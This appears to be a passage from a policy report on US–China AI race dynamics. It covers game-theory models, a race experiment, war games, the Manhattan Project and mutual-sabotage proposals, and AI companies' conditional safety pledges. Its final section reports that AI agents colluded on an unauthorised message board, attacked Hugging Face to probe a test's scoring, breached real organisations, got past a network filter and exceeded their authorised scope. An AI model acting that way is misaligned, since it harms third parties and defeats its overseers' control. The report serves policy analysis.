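| Only its own capability | 33 percent | 78 percent |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42 percent | 67 percent |

In both columns, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team in that position would be giving up safety for a small chance of changing the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When both capabilities are known, two strong teams may find that they are almost level, and then both take fewer safety precautions. But a team may also find that it is too far behind to compete, which is why, in the second column, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own.

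In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With d = 0.2, the state ahead wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, and 88 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e again.

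More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities was riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was above about 6, and safer below that. Openness is therefore more useful early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, than near the finish.

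Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that race. But the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind and started the space race. The researchers chose these cases to explain their model, so the cases do not test it.

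Epoch AI, CAISI and UK AISI provide public information of this kind when they publish estimates of China's lag. A report that the gap has almost closed could make both countries less careful, while a report that it is wide could calm them. Keeping such estimates secret would also have a drawback, since Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

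In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope for an international treaty on AI safety "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes him as an example of the view that an arms race makes stopping impossible. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to be careful if the other is too.

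The same payoffs can produce either game. Suppose the two countries are equally capable, enmity is 0.5, and each must either race or be careful, which carries no risk. A country that races always beats a careful one. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Each cell lists the American payoff first, then the Chinese one.

If racing carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, the result is a prisoner's dilemma:

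| | China is careful | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US is careful** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.45, 0.90 |
| **US races** | 0.90, 0.45 | 0.68, 0.68 |

If racing carries a 40 percent risk, it is a stag hunt:

| | China is careful | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US is careful** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.30, 0.60 |
| **US races** | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Under these rules, the game changes from one to the other when the risk equals half the enmity, here 25 percent. The relevant risk is the one leaders believe in. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in a Yale student journal, also treats states' perceptions of benefits and harms as central to whether they can coordinate. Two governments that both think racing has a 40 percent chance of ending in disaster can still race, but only because each expects the other to.

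Verification works differently in the two games. In the stag hunt, it only has to reassure each government about the other. With the payoffs above, a government should be careful if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to be careful. Inspectors could provide that confidence without any power to punish.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing even if it knows the other side is being careful, so verification helps only if getting caught has consequences. If inspectors catch a cheating country early enough for the other to start racing too, the cheating country gets 0.68 instead of 0.90, which is less than the 0.75 it would have had by keeping its promise. With these payoffs, inspectors would need to catch more than two-thirds of violations in time to deter cheating. A system that discovers a secret training run a year later might be good enough in a stag hunt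 but fail to deter cheating in the prisoner's dilemma.

When one country is ahead, it is more important to verify the follower's safety than the leader's. In the earlier race, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, racing gives the leader a payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both promised complete safety, the leader would still win, and their payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. The leader would have no reason to cheat, but the follower could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore depend most on checking China, at least while it is behind.

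That is hard to ask of the weaker side. Hatz describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear technology. Some scholars believe the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In the model, if enmity is 1, the follower also has nothing to gain from signing, because its payoff is 0 whether it loses a safe race or a dangerous one.

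### Why safety research can raise total risk

The two tables also show how safer technology can lead to more disasters. Suppose researchers reduce the risk that racing causes a disaster from 40 to 10 percent. Before, both countries could trust each other to be careful, and the total risk was zero. Afterwards both race, and the total risk is 10 percent.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, found this effect, called risk compensation, in a more detailed model. Two states gradually learn more about a technology, and in each period they can deploy their most powerful version, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. In one example, with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, neither state deployed anything at first if the most powerful version carried more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. Below about 17 percent, both deployed their most powerful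 versions immediately. Reducing the risk from just above 17 percent to just below it would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

The paradox is a weak argument against safety research in general. Once both sides are deploying their most powerful technology, making it safer reduces the total risk. Since AI companies already release powerful models quickly, better safety methods for those models probably help. The paradox is more plausible for weapons that armed forces have so far held back because they don't trust them, such as fully autonomous ones.

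In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead is never more dangerous when capabilities are known. In Stafford and colleagues' newer model it can be, because a capable follower that badly wants to win may gamble on technology it does not yet understand. If the follower caught up, it would have a fair chance of winning with a safer version and might become more cautious. According to Hatz's review, this model shows the danger of closely matched competitors, but that is true only when enmity is moderate or the follower is too weak to gamble.

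For chip controls, this means a moderate American lead could be worse than either a small or a very large one. Stafford and colleagues warn against using this result to manipulate the gap and think reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk.

### How well the assumptions fit the United States and China

Armstrong and colleagues assume that whoever builds the first powerful AI wins everything. So far, developers in second place have also benefited. Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months and still win American customers. That would change if AI began to improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months became decisive. But a government that believes the winner takes everything will accept more risk, even if that belief is wrong.

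If a race can have several winners, losing is less damaging, which should make everyone more careful. But several winners also means more systems powerful enough to cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues looked at races in which the loser's precautions matter too, for example because both sides run dangerous tests. States then chose less safety, because each bore the whole slowdown from its own precautions, while part of the benefit depended on the other state's precautions.

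The model also has only one round. In reality the two governments deal with each other repeatedly, as they have over chips and minerals, and each can reward or punish the other later. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions both sides keep to it out of self-interest. Such a pact would be harder to maintain near a decisive breakthrough, since the winner might no longer need to fear retaliation. The one-round model also leaves out other options that real competitors have, such as sabotaging a rival or pausing and starting again.

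The model also assumes that safety work always slows development. A commenter on *AI Arms Race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, suggested that developers would need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. That is true of ordinary reliability, since a programming assistant that deletes its users' files is both unsafe and hard to sell. But a company that spends three months testing whether its model could escape human control delays its release, and most customers will not notice the difference. Unfortunately, the assumption best fits this kind of testing, which guards against the worst disasters.

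The model's least realistic assumption is that each country is a single team. The nearest rival limits how careful a leader can be, and the leading American company's nearest rivals are other American companies.

If the formula is extended so that enmity differs between rivals, each rival limits the leader's safety to its own Δ/e. Suppose an American competitor is 0.1 behind with enmity of 0.3, and a Chinese one is 0.4 behind with enmity of 0.9. The American competitor limits the leader's safety to 0.33 and the Chinese one to 0.44, so a ban that stopped the Chinese company completely would leave the leader's safety at 0.33. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how domestic competition can cancel the benefit of a lead over China.

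*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts them towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Beyond a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Mergers and binding commitments could reduce the danger in some cases. A government that encourages more companies to enter the race in order to beat China could therefore increase the risk from its own companies.

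Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, treats the United States and China each as a single player. Under standard investment theory, an investor facing extreme uncertainty should wait, yet both countries are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could fail catastrophically. Tan explains this as a game in which each tries to act before the other. The explanation is plausible for governments, but it leaves out disagreement within them and among their citizens. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63 percent of Americans in a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly.

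### An experiment with 338 people

Formal models show what happens if players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. The researchers recruited 338 participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points per round. For example, if the other player chose Safe, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

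A winner could still lose everything in a "setback". The chance of this was the maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured with a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

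The strongest other pattern the researchers found was that players copied their opponents. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that one developer's corner-cutting spreads to others, but the researchers caution that their analysis does not prove that one player's move caused the next.

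The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was that those who were behind were less likely to choose Unsafe next.

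The experiment is also not a direct test of Armstrong and colleagues' model. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster in the model harms everyone. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. The results are therefore better evidence of how people react to each other during a race than of whether competition makes them less safe.

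### War games about the United States and China

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that comes closer to the real competition. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams secretly choose their policies and AI research, and a facilitator then announces what happens. If a team builds AI powerful enough to transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll usually helps decide whether that AI is safe.

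The researchers drew on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI on the same final turn, so there was no single winner. Company players stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in their own research. States tended to form blocs with their own companies, and a losing side sometimes used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

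Agreements were possible but fragile. Teams that waited until the end usually failed to find terms that both states could accept, and hasty deals often broke down in the last minutes. Sometimes a company signed a treaty to stop advancing AI until safety research had caught up, then continued in secret. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

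After an election, a new American president might also abandon an earlier one's approach, which is another reason to doubt models that treat a country as one player with fixed aims. The Chinese teams were generally more consistent, although this may partly reflect how the mostly Western participants imagined China.

The games are more useful for identifying possible problems than for measuring how often they occur. The three people who designed and led the games also wrote up the results, with a fourth researcher. They kept standard records for only 17 of the 43 games and did not report how many ended in disaster. Many players already worked in AI or were training to, and 21 of the games took place in Britain. Because the designers wrote the rules to make companies race ahead unless governments acted, the fact that companies usually raced is weak evidence about how real companies behave.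 The broken agreements are more informative because no rule required players to cheat.

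## Proposals to win or deter: an AGI Manhattan Project and mutual sabotage

Two American proposals take seriously the possibility that the first country to build very powerful AI wins everything, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but they draw opposite conclusions. Under the first, from November 2024, the United States should race to build AI that matches people at most intellectual work (AGI). Under the second, from March 2025, the United States and China should each expect the other to sabotage any such attempt at dominance.

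### The commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This is the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and all 12 members of the commission approved the report. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects American security.

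The commission's version would mostly pay private companies, whereas the original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret government laboratories. Congress would give the executive branch money and the power to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms. The Pentagon would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence purchasing, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first. The recommendation doesn't include a budget, deadline or safety requirement.

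Its definition of AGI is also closer to superintelligence than it first appears. It begins with systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The more powerful the system, the more reason China has to stop the United States from building it.

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the Pentagon. Ding's history of earlier technologies casts doubt on Helberg's claim.

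The commission's evidence about China's intentions is thin. Its summary describes a Chinese strategy to dominate key sectors, including AI, chips, aviation, batteries and robotics. That is good evidence of industrial ambition, but not of a government project to build AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report as calling the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, but a close contest is not evidence of what either side is trying to build. The commission could reply that a government that waits for proof of a secret project may find out too late. That risk would justify more spying and some contingency planning, but it is a weak case for announcing a race, which might persuade China to start such a project.

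### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject the commission's plan because they think China would not wait passively for it to succeed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt chaired the earlier national commission on AI. When the paper was published, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data.

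*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the programme as a compound in the American desert, which satellites could easily see and missiles could hit. If the United States succeeded, China would be at its mercy. If the United States lost control of its AI, China would still be in danger. Either way, China would have a reason to attack before the work was finished. The compound is the paper's addition, since the commission recommended paying companies that already have data centres in many places. But large data centres are also easy to find, so the objection still applies.

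Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to disable its project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the case, because neither country can protect its AI projects from the other. If both governments recognise this, neither should try to dominate the other through AI. They see the stalemate as a way to gain time for inspections and agreements, and do not expect it to last for decades.

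The project Hendrycks and colleagues fear most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. In their example, an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human is copied 10,000 times. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They think doing this at full speed would probably lead to loss of control. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials racing a rival would accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control.

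For MAIM to work, each government must be able to see what the other is building. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy, because one undiscovered flaw in iPhones or the messaging program Slack would let a government spy on most AI companies. They advise against trying to secure the companies against another great power, because that could take years and drive away Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of research staff at most American AI companies. They would instead aim for security that keeps out terrorists.

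Each side must then know that the other is ready to act, and how. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on a ladder of responses, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war:

| Step | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and spying on their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model parameters, spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
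| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Bombing data centres or their power stations |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

A government would normally start with one of the milder options, such as covert sabotage. The model for this is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Training a large model often goes wrong without any interference, so the victim might never realise it had been sabotaged. This keeps diplomatic damage low, but it also weakens deterrence. A company that blames a software fault will fix it and try again, and its government will learn nothing about the rival's resolve.

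Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying data centres to protect them would make construction take three to five times as long and could bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, adding more chips later would be harder still, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. A rival could also sabotage the site during the years of construction.

To keep a conflict limited, they recommend building large data centres far from cities. They also want inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots. AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, which would protect its secrets. Governments could also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972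 to limit missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists red lines that are clear, well communicated and possible to monitor as requirements, along with a rival that is able and willing to act. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the responses in some detail, but their trigger is vague because a project is at risk if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable danger. "Fully autonomous research" would be a clearer line, but companies are likely to approach it gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. Inspections and agreed definitions would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend both, but they also list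 "define escalation thresholds" among the open-ended problems that have no purely technical solution.

AI capabilities are also harder to assess than stocks of planes and missiles, which can be counted. Measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, and spies may learn that a company is training a large model without learning what it will be able to do. Spying may also get harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect governments to protect their most important AI projects much better than companies do now, perhaps with AI systems that find and repair security flaws. They put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, and think the top levels are out of reach for at least the next few months.

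This matters because MAIM depends on having options short of bombing. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that even countries with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks during wars. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also notes, MAIM needs AI projects to be secure enough that criminals cannot steal the models, yet open enough that a foreign intelligence service can watch and disrupt them. No government is likely to keep its defences at that level on purpose unless it trusts its rival to do the same.

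Sabotage is easiest if a project needs one enormous training run in one place, so dispersed computing is a problem in the longer run. Better algorithms and chips let developers do more with less computing power, and they can increasingly train a model across several sites. Eventually they may not need a giant data centre to go beyond today's best models. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI development may become less centralised, and hope that AI-run inspections could cope. They can also say that they promise only a temporary delay. A more immediate problem is that Chinese companies rent much of their computing power abroad. To stop a Chinese project in Malaysia, the United States might have to attack a data centre in a friendly country, possibly one full of American-owned chips.

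The most serious objection is that the threat could cause the war it is meant to prevent. One government might wrongly conclude that its rival was training a superintelligence and bomb the suspected site. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that physical attacks are probably unnecessary and that remote sites would limit casualties. They also argue that states would be tempted to attack a bid for dominance anyway, so it is better to prepare rules in advance.

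Past crises offer some support to both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless computing. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a visible intelligence explosion might make a country just as willing to take that risk.

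The nuclear comparison fails in an important respect. Under mutual assured destruction, a state that attacks first is destroyed in return, so both sides prefer to wait. Under MAIM, a state that attacks first delays its rival's project, and the victim loses time and money but can start again. The penalty for pursuing superintelligence is therefore much smaller, and a government that sees it as a path to lasting power may think it worth several attempts. Nuclear deterrence also relies on everyone knowing how terrible the weapons are. MAIM works only if leaders already believe that advanced AI is extremely dangerous or decisive, and if each knows that the other believes it, but many may regard superintelligence as science fiction.

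Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded sceptically to MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less dismissive. They think sabotage could help gain time if a catastrophe or a decisive breakthrough were close, but cannot tell whether MAIM would carry a higher risk of nuclear war than an open race. They also see a risk that a long standoff would lead each country to build AI that seeks power over its enemies, and that such AI might later be harder for anyone to control. However, the extra time could also help researchers prevent this.

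### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued against a national project in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), published a month after the commission's report. They accept two premises that make racing attractive: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and act rationally. But they argue that the same premises also make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

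First, if China knows that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, it has a strong reason to attack while it still can. Second, an AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces could probably also overpower the people who built it, and a race leaves them less time to prevent that. Third, if the builders do keep control, a president or a small group would have the same overwhelming power over other Americans, and courts and elections might not be able to restrain them. Winning the race could therefore end the democracy that the United States was racing to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments would be better off if they both held back, provided each could check that the other was doing so.

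A supporter of racing can answer part of this argument by rejecting one of its premises. If superintelligence would bring only a modest advantage, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to race. If Chinese leaders do not take superintelligence seriously, they are unlikely to start a war over it, but the AI would be no easier to control.

Aschenbrenner, who dismissed hopes for a treaty, argued in 2024 that the United States could make a race safer by spending part of its lead on safety work and then negotiating international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan assumes China would not attack first, and that Washington would then either frighten Beijing into accepting its rules or overthrow its government at a tolerable cost. They say it also assumes the American government would choose to spend its lead on safety,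 and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

Their own October 2026 paper names defeat, war and loss of control as the three risks of a race. On war, they are especially concerned that shorter decision times would tempt governments to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated retaliation, is a precedent. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, the source of most advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

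On loss of control, they cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such an AI would not necessarily escape control or cause a disaster, so the figure is evidence that the worry is common among experts, not an estimate of the danger.

### The numbers in "Against racing to AGI"

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who co-wrote the paper with a third author, had already made a more formal case against racing in 2025. They ask whether racing is in a country's own interest, leaving aside what would be good for the world. They start with the payoffs a supporter of racing might assign and change them in three steps. The table combines their four versions. Each number is the payoff to one country, and both countries face the same set of payoffs.

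| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1 because racing raises several catastrophic risks at once. Better technical methods for making AI follow its designers' intentions would directly address only one of these risks. They would not stop a dictator from misusing obedient AI or a frightened rival from starting a war. New laws and treaties take time, and a race would leave less of it. Racing also makes safety research less useful. If development goes twice as fast,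 researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and a test that reveals a danger helps little if nobody is willing to stop.

The paper lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. A country might need to be many steps ahead to get one, and its rival could stay close by stealing models, distilling them or sabotaging the leader. An intelligence explosion could create a larger gap, but would also make it more likely that no country controlled the result.

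Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Countries that cooperated could share safety research, agree on tests and check each other's compliance. Cooperation would also be less likely than deterrence to lead to war.

The conclusion depends on that last change. The first change leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that after the second, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still weakly dominant, because it ties with holding back if the rival holds back and is better if the rival races. A cautious government would therefore race. By contrast, if mutual restraint is worth 5, the game is a stag hunt even with all of the supporters' other numbers.

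The value of cooperation also determines how much trust is needed. With the final payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the rival would have to be more than two-thirds likely to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so these thresholds are illustrations. Still, they show how much the decision to hold back depends on whether cooperation would work, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explicitly leave open how likely the necessary cooperation is. A supporter of racing who expects China to cheat will not accept 5 as the value of mutual restraint.

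The table gives a country 0 for holding back while its rival races, which ranks being dominated by a rival below a race in which both sides risk catastrophe. If a two-sided race had a high enough chance of killing everyone, its value would fall below 0, and a country should then hold back even if its rival raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but do not build it into their table. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic and that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

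Some cooperation would make sense even between governments that expect each other to cheat. Rendall and colleagues recommend giving a rival any method that helps keep AI under control, since no country gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions could also make a rival's weapons more reliable, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more effective.

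## AI companies' promises to pause and what they did in 2026

Mutual restraint requires someone to hold back while a rival might not. AI companies face that choice more often than governments do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules for it, which let each company relax its own requirements because of what its competitors do. But in summer 2026 both companies stopped some of their work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

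### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2023 text allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but not for ordinary competition.

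Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's promise to pause development of dangerous AI. It took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use of Claude, but Anthropic attributed the change to competition. It argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", but it dropped the promise because it expected to need the freedom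 later.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate much of AI research, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong case that not even a powerful state could steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises research on better security, detailed logs of its own AI development and published reports on the risks. It will delay a model because of danger only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors:

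| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It is clearly ahead in building a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that its own is safe | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay if it has to |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

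"Highly capable" means, roughly, able to fit two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards. The table has no row for this case, which is the dangerous one in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models already create the same dangers, it must publish a comparison with those companies. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the decision. These requirements make a reckless decision harder to hide but do not prevent it.

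Anthropic's policy refers to "competitors" and "other AI developers" without naming China or any rival company. A Chinese developer could count as a competitor, but American developers are closer behind, so they will usually determine whether Anthropic has a significant lead.

A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, fairly called the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive". But a promise that a company would have broken under pressure is worth little, and Anthropic has added some outside checks. In April 2026 it let the trust request external reviews of its risk reports and veto the choice of reviewers. The competitor rules are still listed in the contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

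### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI had written a similar exception ten months earlier, in April 2025, when it announced a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the company wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

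This clause also doesn't name China or any company, so a release by xAI or Meta would trigger it just as a Chinese developer's would. Readers could easily have had a Chinese developer in mind, because OpenAI published the clause three months after DeepSeek released R1.

The last condition limits how far the clause can lower standards. Two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more careful than the other. But the condition is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its leaders approve or reject the recommendations of its safety staff, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was one of the main targets of criticism when the framework came out. In August 2026 Axios reported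 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

Both companies gave competition as their reason for weakening a promise, which is about as direct as evidence of this effect gets. But this evidence only covers their promises, and a company may never use an exception it has written for itself.

### The incidents and pauses of summer 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Its purpose was apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

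On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The pauses that followed mostly concerned reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), in which a model often acts as an agent on realistic tasks.

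| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What led to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack, and concern about its models' cyber skills |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cyber tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training | Breaches during its own tests |
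| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent that got around a network filter |

OpenAI gave the dates of its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reports differ on the reason for the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. AP linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

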